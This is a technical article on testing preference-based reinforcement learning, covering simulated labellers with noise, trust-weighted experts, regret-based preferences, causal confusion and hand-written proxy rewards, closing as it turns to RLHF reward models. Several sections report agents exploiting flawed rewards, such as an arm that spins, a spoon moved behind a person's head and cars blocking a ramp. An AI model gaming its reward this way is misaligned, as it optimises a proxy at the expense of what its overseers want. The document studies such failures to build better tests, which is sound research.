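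This rule assumes that rewards are positive. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, so an average 50-step segment totals −50 and the threshold is −5. The Skip teacher would then discard nearly every pair, since hardly any segment reaches −5. In Lee and colleagues' algorithm, even the Oracle teacher would skip these pairs, because its threshold is 0 and both totals are negative. Anyone who uses these teachers on a task with penalties should explicitly switch off the skip step when it is not wanted.

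The Stoc teacher has no such adjustment, so its error rate depends on the size of the rewards. A 50-step segment in Walker can earn at most 50 points, and early in training two segments may well differ by only half a point, in which case the teacher prefers the wrong one 38% of the time. Meta-World's rewards are larger, and if two segments differ by 10 points in total, the teacher errs about once in 22,000 answers. A result for "the stochastic teacher" is therefore hard to interpret without the share of labels it got wrong.

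### What wrong labels do to PEBBLE and PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues ran two algorithms with these teachers. PrefPPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' method, trains the policy with PPO, a common algorithm that copes fairly well with a changing reward because it learns only from fresh experience. PEBBLE reuses old experience, so it needs less new experience, and it recalculates the rewards of all stored steps whenever the reward model changes. Before PEBBLE's teacher is involved, the agent seeks out varied states so that the first questions show more than random movements. Lee and colleagues added this phase to PrefPPO too, to make the comparison fair.

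PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, and by a wide margin on the robot arm tasks. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Softening the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05 hardly helped.

B-Pref presents these results as plots. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) gives exact figures for PEBBLE's ratios, from its own runs with the same kinds of teacher. The Stoc column below is labeled "Noisy" in that paper.

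| Task and number of labels | Oracle | Mistake | Stoc | Myopic | Skip | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Quadruped, 250 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sweep Into, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

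On Quadruped, 2,000 labels with a tenth of them wrong gave about the same result as 250 perfect ones, so the mistakes raised the number of labels needed about eightfold. Simple statistics would predict a much smaller increase. Flipping a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels at random shrinks the average signal in a label by a factor of $1 - 2\epsilon$, so averaging out the errors takes about $1/(1 - 2\epsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 1.6 times as many at $\epsilon = 0.1$. But a neural network can fit individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out, and in online training the resulting reward shapes the behaviour that supplies the next questions. Mistakes did less harm on Walker, where 1,000 labels from the Mistake teacher (0.76) roughly matched 500 from Oracle (0.74).

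The Stoc column is consistent with the point about scale. The stochastic teacher lowers performance almost as much as the Mistake teacher on Quadruped, but not at all on Button Press. The Myopic teacher lowers performance only slightly on Quadruped with 2,000 labels, although about half of its weight falls on the last seven of the 50 steps. A walking gait repeats itself, so the end of a clip probably resembles the beginning.

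### Why a tie can beat a perfect answer

Lee and colleagues noticed that on Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than Oracle. In the later figures, Equal beats Oracle in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of task and label budget. The individual gaps are small compared with the variation between runs (Quadruped's 0.94 and 1.1 have spreads of 0.15 and 0.26), but Equal would be unlikely to win 14 times by chance alone. The evidence for Skip is weaker. It beats Oracle at all four budgets on Quadruped but loses at two of the four on Button Press.

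A likely reason is that Oracle never makes mistakes, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes that mistakes are more common when the totals are close. Oracle prefers 6 to 5.5 with the same certainty as 6 to 0. If the learned reward already has the correct totals for A and B, it predicts a probability of 0.62 that A is preferred, so Oracle's label still produces a loss of 0.47 and pushes the two totals further apart. A tie label pushes them together. Neither label leads to the true gap of 0.5, but a gap of zero is closer to it than the ever-larger gap that Oracle's label encourages.

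Questions that end in ties do not seem to be wasted. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain produced both more ties and higher returns than choosing pairs at random.

The gain from skipping is harder to explain, partly because Lee and colleagues describe the skipping in two ways. In their discussion of the results, the Skip teacher leaves out pairs with similar behaviour, but in their algorithm it leaves out pairs in which both segments earn little. A discarded pair also uses up a question in their pseudocode, so the agent trained with the Skip teacher did better with fewer labels.

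### Robustness to bad labels can be an illusion

Suppose someone tests preference learning with AWR on D4RL's Hopper-Medium, where a constant reward did slightly better than the true one and would have a B-Pref ratio of 1.04. A teacher that answers at random should leave the learner with a nearly trivial reward. The method would look immune to any amount of label noise because AWR can do well on this task without informative labels.

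Trivial or wrong rewards would probably fail on B-Pref's own tasks. The agents have no recorded data to rely on, and episodes don't end early when the walking bodies fall. PEBBLE's training algorithm also rewards the policy for acting unpredictably, so with a reward of zero it would drift towards random actions. Still, the opening phase teaches an agent to move in varied ways, and Lee and colleagues did not report how well an agent would perform after that phase alone.

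Their program can supply the missing baseline without new code. With $\beta = 0$ or $\epsilon = 0.5$ the labels are coin flips, so the whole procedure runs as usual but learns nothing from the teacher. With $\beta \to \infty$ and $\epsilon = 1$ the teacher reverses every answer, which corresponds to the negated true reward. The coin-flip run gives the score a proper lower reference point:

$$\text{share of the labels' benefit that survives} = \frac{J_\epsilon - J_{0.5}}{J_0 - J_{0.5}}$$

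where $J_\epsilon$ is the agent's score when the teacher flips a share $\epsilon$ of its answers. If an agent scores 95 with perfect labels, 90 with a tenth of them wrong and 85 with coin flips, it keeps 95% of its score but only half of what the labels contributed. If $J_0$ and $J_{0.5}$ are nearly equal, the fraction is meaningless, and so is any claim about robustness on that task.

The missing baseline matters most where researchers combine faulty teachers with D4RL recordings. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, which groups users with similar tastes and learns one reward per group. Its 30 scripted users label single segments as good or bad, and each gives different weights to three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. For each label, Kim and colleagues draw one of B-Pref's five faults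 at random. They report the share of labels altered, 16% or 28%, which is more informative than a list of settings. PREC mostly keeps its lead over other methods at both rates.

Four fifths of the recordings come from medium or expert policies, so a policy that copies them is likely to satisfy most users to some degree. On HalfCheetah, removing both of the method's main components lowers average user satisfaction only from 0.798 to 0.786. The small drop could mean that the simpler version also learns good rewards, or that the reward has little influence on this task. The comparison includes a policy trained on everyone's pooled labels but none trained on a reward of zero, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

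### Errors that depend on the behaviour

The Mistake teacher is as likely to misjudge a walk against a fall as two nearly identical walks. A person is not. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the probability of a flip depend on the two segments. They compare several rules with uniform noise, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong:

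- distance noise flips labels on segments that resemble each other, measured either directly or after a neural network has compressed them;
- magnitude noise depends on how much the torques differ between the two segments;
- margin noise flips the labels on which the current reward model is least certain;
- hybrid noise combines the last rule with one of the others.

Such errors should be harder to filter out. *RIME* (2024) filters labels by comparing each one with the reward model's own prediction. It trusts the labels that agree and reverses some of those that strongly disagree. If the model gives segment A a 99% chance of being preferred and the teacher picks B, the label's loss is 4.6, which stands out. If the model gives A a 55% chance, the wrong label has a loss of 0.80 and the right one 0.60, so the filter can hardly distinguish them.

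With uniform noise below 50%, most answers to any question are still correct, so a large enough dataset shows the right order. More labels don't fix margin noise, because it flips every label below its uncertainty threshold and so makes the majority wrong in that region.

Li, Kethireddy and Das ran RIME five times on each combination of task, rule and noise level. These are some of the final returns:

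| Task | Labels flipped | Uniform | Distance | Margin | Distance and margin combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 10% | 847.8 | 776.7 | 917.9 | 762.2 |
| Walker | 40% | 119.7 | 359.9 | 113.4 | 170.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 652.0 | 585.1 | 549.6 | 562.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 40% | 308.5 | 270.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Quadruped | 10% | 575.1 | 443.3 | 459.7 | 326.1 |
| Quadruped | 40% | 102.3 | 89.3 | 120.2 | 90.7 |

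The paper emphasises that at 10% noise, behaviour-dependent errors lowered the return more than uniform errors in 83% of cases (20 of 24 comparisons), but this counts every difference, however small. On Quadruped, for example, magnitude noise scored 567.9 against 575.1 for uniform noise, with standard deviations of 168 and 270. At 20% noise, behaviour-dependent errors lowered the return more in only 11 of 24 comparisons.

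Whether behaviour-dependent errors do more harm than uniform noise depends heavily on the task. Across all noise levels, they did more harm in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and 11 of 32 on Walker. The strongest evidence is on HalfCheetah at 40% noise, where agents kept about 300 points under uniform noise but learned nothing under two of the behaviour-dependent rules. On Walker, even a rule that Li, Kethireddy and Das designed to evade RIME's filter did less damage than uniform noise at every noise level.

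Plain distance noise is often mild. As they point out, similar segments usually have similar total rewards, so the reward model learns little that is badly wrong when the teacher confuses them.

A small test with vision-language models as teachers shows that a teacher's error rate can be a poor guide to how well the agent learns. On CartPole, the smallest model got 45.8% of its answers wrong, which is close to chance. Its agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform noise at the same rate (closer to zero is better). Most of the model's errors were on images that looked alike. The middle-sized model got only 7% wrong, but its agent scored −158, compared with −22 under uniform noise. This second comparison is weak evidence because the larger models had only one run each.

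They also argue that RIME often loses to methods without a filter, but only their HalfCheetah result supports this. They compared RIME with three such methods, including PEBBLE, and it failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped.

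### Several teachers, one of them reversed

Labels often come from several people, and one of them may be consistently wrong, for instance because they misread the instructions and always pick the worse clip. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) simulates three reliable experts and a fourth that either reverses its preferences or answers at random. No two experts label the same pair, so the learner cannot take a majority vote.

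Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each expert $k$ along with the reward. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the learned totals for two segments, the predicted probability that expert $k$ prefers the first is

$$P_k(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R_1 - R_2)}}$$

With $\alpha_k = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With $\alpha_k = 0$ the formula always gives one half, so the labels have no influence. With a negative value, the expert's answers count as evidence for the opposite preference.

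On Sweep Into with one reversed expert, TriTrust-PBRL reached an 85% success rate, RIME reached about half that, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. An agent trained on the true reward reached 100%. When the fourth expert answered at random instead of in reverse, every method learned something and the gaps between them narrowed.

For a learner that ignores who gave each label, a mix of reliable and unreliable experts is equivalent to a single teacher that makes random mistakes. If the pairs go to the experts at random, one reversed expert in four has the same effect as a teacher that flips 25% of its answers, and one random expert in four has the same effect as a teacher that flips 12.5%. PEBBLE's failure is therefore what we would expect from the Mistake teacher at a higher error rate. Recording which expert gave each label helps only methods that use this information. For such a method, an expert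 that consistently reverses its answers can even be useful. On Walker, TriTrust-PBRL with 500 labels scored 533 with two reliable experts, two random ones and one reversed, but 263 when the reversed expert also answered at random.

Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the formula's predictions unchanged, so the true reward and its negation fit the labels equally well. To address this, Hosseini and colleagues start with a learned reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, so that the majority determines the sign. In simulations without a policy, this method found the right sign in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one reversed, and in none with one reliable expert and three reversed. When the learned reward started out large and random, the method succeeded in only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority.

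A method like this can learn exactly the negated reward, so the experimenter needs a task on which that error lowers performance. On Hopper-Medium, ATAC did better with the negated reward than with the true one, so the worst failure of the trust mechanism would look like a success there.

### Teachers who judge regret

All of these simulated teachers share an assumption, that a person judges a segment by the reward inside it. Knox and colleagues dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done from where it started. If every action has a predictable result and rewards are not discounted, the regret of a segment is

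$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return available from state $s$. The regret model puts the negative of this number into the preference formula in place of the summed reward.

Suppose an agent loses a point at every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments earn −2, so even B-Pref's perfect teacher has no basis for choosing. The first segment ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A teacher that judges by regret prefers the first with probability 0.98, as most people surely would.

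Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted a set of human preferences better than summed reward did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) adds that regret-based preferences can identify a reward in cases where sums cannot. For example, they can identify the reward's zero point. In Freire and colleagues' EarlyTerm tasks, a teacher that compares summed rewards reveals nothing, but a teacher that judges regret would prefer a segment that ends with the agent leaving if each step loses a point, and one in which the agent stays if each step earns a point.

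What happens if people judge regret but the software assumes sums? The learned "reward" then approximates the optimal advantage, the amount by which an action falls short of the best one:

$$A^*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

This is the true reward plus a shaping term that uses $V^*$ to rate states. The best policy therefore stays the same, and the mistaken reward may even be easier to learn from because it gives credit for progress immediately. But the arbitrary constant remains and can mislead the agent if episodes vary in length.

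The choice between the two models may matter less for B-Pref's tasks than in this example, because their dense rewards already give credit for progress. It matters more on tasks that reward only final success, where most pairs of segments have equal reward sums and a summing teacher can only label them ties or pick one arbitrarily. An experimenter could add a regret teacher for those tasks, but would first have to estimate $V^*$, for instance from an agent trained on the true reward.

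Even regret may not fully explain how people judge clips, since it assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Whether a robot heading for a narrow gap looks efficient or reckless, for instance, depends on how much the viewer trusts its steering. The paper's synthetic experiments also showed that it is often suboptimal for labellers to assume a perfect agent.

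*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to bring people's judgements closer to the preference model that the software assumes. It also notes that summed reward remains popular partly because it makes learning a reward simpler. The regret model needs new estimates of the best achievable return whenever the learned reward changes.

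## Tasks on which plausible but wrong rewards fail

A bad learned reward can still succeed on a task where a reward of zero fails. When preference learning goes wrong, the learned reward more often tracks something that merely accompanied success in the data than comes out as zero. Examples are the colour of the object the robot picked up or, in language models, the length of an answer. Researchers call such a feature spurious and the resulting mistake causal confusion. The learned reward still predicts the teacher's answers well, because the feature accompanies good behaviour in the recordings, but it fails once an agent finds a way to produce the feature without succeeding.

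### Two features that agree on every training pair

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture of a true part and a spurious part:

$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha) s$$

Here $q$ is what the teacher cares about, $s$ is the spurious feature, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on $q$. The paper is about generative AI, but the formula works equally well for a small control task.

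Suppose an agent in a corridor has ten steps to reach a goal and stay there. Let $q$ be 1 on each step at the goal and $s$ be 1 on each step the agent stands still, and let the reward be $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$. In every recording the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, so $q$ and $s$ are equal at every step. An agent that starts three steps away therefore gets a total reward of 7, and one that starts seven steps away gets 3, for any value of $\alpha$. The Bradley-Terry model always gives a probability of 0.98 that the teacher prefers the first recording. More recordings of this kind would not help to determine $\alpha$, and a check on held-out pairs would give a perfect result even for $\alpha = 0$, which rewards only standing still.

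Suppose a new agent trains on this reward and starts $d$ steps from the goal. It earns $10 - d$ by walking there and $10(1 - \alpha)$ by standing still from the beginning, so it walks only if $d < 10\alpha$.

| Weight on the true part | Learned return for standing still | Start 3 steps away (walking earns 7) | Start 7 steps away (walking earns 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Walks to the goal | Walks to the goal |
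| 0.5 | 5 | Walks to the goal | Stands still |
| 0 | 10 | Stands still | Stands still |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent gets a perfect true score from the nearer start and zero from the farther one. An agent trained on a reward of zero has no reason to walk from either start, so both versions of the task pass the zero-reward check, but only the version with the farther start exposes the mistake.

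The dynamics (the rules by which actions change the environment) matter in the same way. If the floor moved like a conveyor belt everywhere except at the goal, an agent could stand still only at the goal, and even $\alpha = 0$ would lead to perfect behaviour.

A designer who wants plausible but wrong rewards to fail can therefore:

- give the reward model an input that goes along with the true reward in the training data but does not cause it;
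- break that link at test time by changing the colours, the starting positions or the dynamics;
- freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it, so that the teacher cannot correct the mistake along the way;
- report the policy's true return next to the reward's accuracy on held-out pairs.

### High accuracy and a robot arm that spins

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) report what they call the first systematic study of the problem. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They made recordings of varying quality by replacing some of an expert's actions with random ones, used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs, and fitted a reward to the labels. They then trained new policies online for a million steps on either the learned reward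 or the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | True return, true-reward policy | True return, learned-reward policy | Success, true-reward policy | Success, learned-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −5.6 | −42.7 | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 128.9 | −27.4 | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 248.4 | −47.2 | 97.0% | 1.3% |

The 52,326 labels came from only 324 recordings, which can form exactly that many pairs. The test pairs came from 60 other recordings made in the same way, so they contained the same coincidences as the training data. Tien and colleagues call the policies' performance disastrous, which describes the results on reaching and scratching better than those on feeding.

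A low true return could also mean that reinforcement learning failed to optimise a good reward. To rule this out, they scored both policies with the learned reward. In feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124. The learned-reward policy also scored higher in the other two tasks, so the training had worked and the reward was at fault. Any test of this kind should include this comparison, which takes almost no extra work once both policies exist.

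The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the recordings, joint speed correlated slightly with high reward, and the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. A bonus of 0.01 per unit of speed would hardly affect a comparison between arms moving at speeds of 1 and 2, but it would add one point per step at a speed of 100. The arm never spun that fast in the recordings, so no label had penalised it.

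Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds from the reward model greatly improved reaching, and performance got worse almost linearly as the researchers put more of them back. Removing them did not help in feeding. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model had learned to give higher reward to a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. A spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth has a difference of −10, which is less than 0, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Removing irrelevant inputs could not fix this error, because it involved the spoon's position, which the true reward also depends on.

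Higher accuracy on held-out pairs did not reliably mean a better policy. When Tien and colleagues added faults to the simulated teacher, some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one can also mislead. Tien and colleagues did this with EPIC, Gleave and colleagues' measure of the distance between reward functions, and the result depended on which states they used. The rewards learned from faulty labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on states from the reward model's training data, but further away on states that the new policies visited. An experimenter who uses such a distance should calculate it on both sets of states.

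Two of their results give reason not to blame every failure on a spurious feature. In a separate feeding experiment, they hid some of the information on which the preferences depended. The learned reward led to 4% success, compared with 97.3% when the reward model saw everything. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% with the same restricted view. A test of causal confusion must therefore show the reward model the true feature as well as the false one, so that the model has a chance to learn the right reward.

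Reward learning failed on the scratching task even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels, full information and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The task evidently requires the reward model to learn a complicated concept, so a low score is poor evidence that a method learned a shortcut.

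### Planting a false cue and taking it away

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) deliberately adds false cues to its tasks, whereas those in Tien and colleagues' tasks were already there. Its benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal, finds a door or fetches a key. In three of them the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings that end at the goal, calm water predicts success, much like standing still in the corridor example. These three tasks are the same in training and testing, because an optimised policy can break the link between calm water and success by stopping away from the goal.

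In the other three tasks, the layouts change between training and testing. During training, the layout follows the false cue 90% of the time: the goal is usually in one place, the right door is usually in the upper wall, or the key is usually yellow. At test time, this link is removed. The remaining 10% of training cases make the test fairer by giving a careful method some evidence from which to learn the right feature. If the two features always agreed, the labels alone could not distinguish them, and a method could pass only through luck or a built-in preference.

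Chen and colleagues learned a reward from recordings and then trained an online policy on it. On Lava, where the agent must cross a row of lava through a gap, the standard method's average return over five seeds was 8.70, with a standard deviation of 12.83. Their own method, which sorts recordings into one ranked list and picks the next recording by how much the reward model is expected to learn from it, averaged 17.65 with a standard deviation of 1.97. Hardly any of the standard method's runs scored close to its average. As they explain, the methods differ mainly in how many of the five runs learn the false goal, so a count of those runs would be more informative than the average. They also acknowledge that five seeds provide only weak statistical evidence that their method is better.

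On Go to Door, all four methods score between 1.55 and 1.68. The comparison does not include an agent trained on the true reward, so the low scores could come from bad rewards or from a policy that cannot solve the task.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design. A robot arm sees a large and a small cube and must pick up, push, place or pull the larger one. In training, the larger cube is always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. At test time the colours are swapped. A reward that follows size alone would still get every pair right, while one that follows colour alone would get every pair wrong.

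ReCouPLe is meant to supply the missing information in words. The teacher adds a reason to each answer, here "the cube is larger", and a language model turns the reason into a vector. ReCouPLe splits the reward model's representation of each recording into a part along this vector and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference. The stricter of its two versions also trains the remainder to give both recordings the same reward. The table shows accuracy when the reward model's input is camera images, averaged over three seeds.

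| Task | Plain model, training colours | Plain model, swapped | Plain model trained on all four tasks, swapped | Strict ReCouPLe trained on all four tasks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

On the pulling task, the plain model had learned almost nothing but colour. Training it on all four tasks, still without giving it reasons, raised its accuracy from 5.3% to 58.7%, because red marks the right cube in two tasks and the wrong one in the other two. Part of ReCouPLe's success therefore comes from the mix of tasks, and only the last two columns show what the reasons add.

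The reward model relied on the same cue much less when its inputs were numerical readings instead of images. With these readings, the plain model's accuracy in pushing was still 98.7% after the swap. A designer should first confirm that a standard method relies on a planted cue, because otherwise the task cannot be used to show that a new method avoids doing so.

When Hwang and colleagues varied the number of labels from 200 to 2,000 per task, the plain model improved only marginally, while ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking with numerical readings rose to 91.3%. The corridor example predicts this, because additional pairs with the same coincidence add no new information about which feature matters.

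### Proxy rewards written by hand

A planted cue may or may not mislead the learner. An experimenter can also write down a wrong reward and train an agent on it, which shows whether that particular error leads to poor performance on the task. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) does this with nine plausible substitutes, or proxies, for the true reward in four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies give the right goals the wrong weights, some measure a goal by the wrong quantity, and one covers only part of the road.

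In the traffic simulator, the agent controls some of the cars that merge onto a highway. The true objective includes short commutes, but one proxy rewards high average speed instead. Agents with small networks learned to merge smoothly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down, which kept the average speed high, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

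Pan and colleagues found that five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward as agents became more capable, and four of those five showed a sudden drop. The other four proxies did not lower it, so a wrong reward does not automatically make a useful test. A high correlation between proxy and true reward does not make a proxy safe either. The two were positively correlated in most cases, including several in which agents exploited the difference between them.

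The strength of the optimiser is therefore part of the test's design. An experimenter who trained only small networks in the traffic simulator would have concluded that speed was a good reward. In Riverraid, the paper's summary, which mainly reflects network size, counts a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying as harmless. But with longer training, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

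*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) turned this kind of environment into a test for preference learning. A method starts with a faulty proxy reward and has to correct it from comparisons.

| Environment | True objective | Fault in the proxy | What an agent trained on the proxy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Balance health, the economy and political cost | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
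| Glucose | Keep a diabetic patient's health risk low | Counts the cost of treatment instead | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Traffic | Keep commutes short | Rewards average speed | Blocks the ramp |
| Tomato garden | Water every tomato | Treats all tomatoes as watered when the agent is at the sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

The glucose task reverses Pan and colleagues' version, in which health risk was the proxy and cost was the true reward. The two papers' glucose results are therefore not comparable, although both use the same simulator.

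Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) keeps the proxy reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and asks the teacher to compare that policy's behaviour with that of a modest reference policy, such as one trained to imitate a few human-like drivers. If the proxy ranks a pair correctly, the training loss discourages any correction. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

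Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score policies on a scale where the reference policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 1. The reference policy is a better lower reference point than a random policy, since a negative score means that optimising the learned reward did worse than leaving the old policy in place. Their main plots stop at −1, so very bad policies all look alike. PBRR matched or beat every other method in all four environments, over three seeds. One competing method optimised the original proxy while staying close to the reference policy, and the researchers used the true reward to choose its distance measure and constraint strength. PBRR still did better, so the proxies' faults are too serious to fix just by keeping the policy close to the reference.

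### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

In online preference learning, when the policy finds a shortcut, the teacher sees it in the next clips and marks it down. The final policy may therefore score well because of repeated corrections, even if the final reward could not train another policy from scratch. The policy's score is enough if the policy is the product, but if the claim is that the method learned what the teacher wants, the reward should be able to train a new policy without further feedback.

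Pan and colleagues describe an early demonstration by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. Agents that optimised a frozen learned reward in three Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, eventually reached high predicted scores but low actual ones.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze their repaired rewards and trained new policies on them with different random seeds, and this worked reliably. When they trained for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose task. A retraining test of ordinary length would therefore not reveal the flaw in the glucose reward. Experimenters should record both the learned and the true return throughout training, because when an agent exploits a flaw, the learned return rises while the true return falls.

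The new policy's starting point can also hide a flaw in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start each policy from the reference policy's weights in three of their four environments. In the tomato garden they use random weights, because an agent that started from the reference weights did not exploit the sprinkler, even with the original faulty proxy. A policy that starts out behaving well may never find the shortcut. Random weights make the test stricter, but an experimenter who plans to deploy a policy trained from a well-behaved one should test that case too.

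### How offline training hides the mistake

Pessimism keeps an offline agent close to the behaviour in its recordings, which protects it from a wrong reward much as it does from a reward of zero. In the corridor example, no recording shows an agent standing still away from the goal. A strongly pessimistic agent trained on $\alpha = 0$ would rate that behaviour poorly because it is unfamiliar, and would walk to the goal as the recorded agents did. The test would then give a perfect score to a reward that contains only the spurious feature. By contrast, Tien and colleagues' arm could learn to spin because it trained in the simulator, where it could try speeds that were not in its recordings.

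An offline test can still reveal a wrong reward if the recordings include the behaviour it favours. Hwang and colleagues trained their policies offline, on recordings of varying quality with the colours swapped. Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with the plain model's rewards or by behaviour cloning. The designer can either add such recordings or let the agent practise online. An online agent can find a shortcut that nobody had in mind, while adding recordings requires the designer to know what the shortcut looks like.

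Testing a reward through online training may lower its score because of errors in states that a cautious agent would never visit. For a method meant only for offline use, the offline score is the relevant one, and the online score shows how much the offline score depends on the agent's caution. The method of making the agent cautious also has to be sound. Tien and colleagues added a penalty, estimated by a second network, for leaving the reward model's training data, but performance got worse because the agent exploited the penalty too.

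### Failures that nobody planted

One objection is that a planted cue tests only for the failure its designer foresaw. A reward model that ignores colour after the swap might still rely on position, lighting or the speed of the arm. A method might also pass because it suits the particular test. ReCouPLe's labels come with the sentence "the cube is larger", which names the right feature outright, whereas real users may give vaguer or wrong reasons. Hwang and colleagues partly address this with a second experiment, in which the background colour is the false cue and the reasons vary from pair to pair. The plain model's accuracy after the swap was 23.3% and 11.3% on the two tasks, compared with 79.3% and 90.0% for the more flexible version of ReCouPLe.

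The objection holds for planted cues but not for the whole approach. A designer can train a new policy on the learned reward and score it by the true one without listing possible wrong cues in advance. Nobody planted the signed difference that sent the spoon behind the person's head, and a designer who had added a misleading colour to that task and tested only for colour would have missed it.

The tomato garden is another example. Its designer built in the sprinkler as the trap, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran ordinary preference learning there, without starting from a faulty proxy. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had learned that visiting more tomatoes is better, but it rewarded every step spent on a tomato, while the true reward counts only the first visit to each. If each such step is worth one point, an agent that reaches a tomato at step 5 and stays until step 100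 collects 96 points under the learned reward after watering one plant. The policies learned to stay at a single tomato.

An open-ended search like this finds a failure without explaining it, and it finds only shortcuts that the environment allows and the optimiser can reach. With a planted cue, the experimenter knows exactly which feature misled the model and can vary how closely it correlates with the true one. A benchmark can use both approaches, and keep some cues secret until the methods are final so that nobody can tune a method to them.

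## Trivial baselines in tests of language-model reward models

Developers also use preference learning to train chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy is a language model, and the teacher compares answers to the same prompt instead of segments. As with Hopper, crediting the improvement to the reward model requires knowing how well the language model would do with a reward that ignores quality.

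### What the starting model and the penalty contribute

An untrained hopper falls over, but a language model can write fluent answers before it receives any reward. It has learned from a huge body of text and usually also from example answers. Reward training then typically maximises

$$R(x, y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The second term is a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Like pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, it keeps the policy close to behaviour that was already reasonable, even if the reward is poor.

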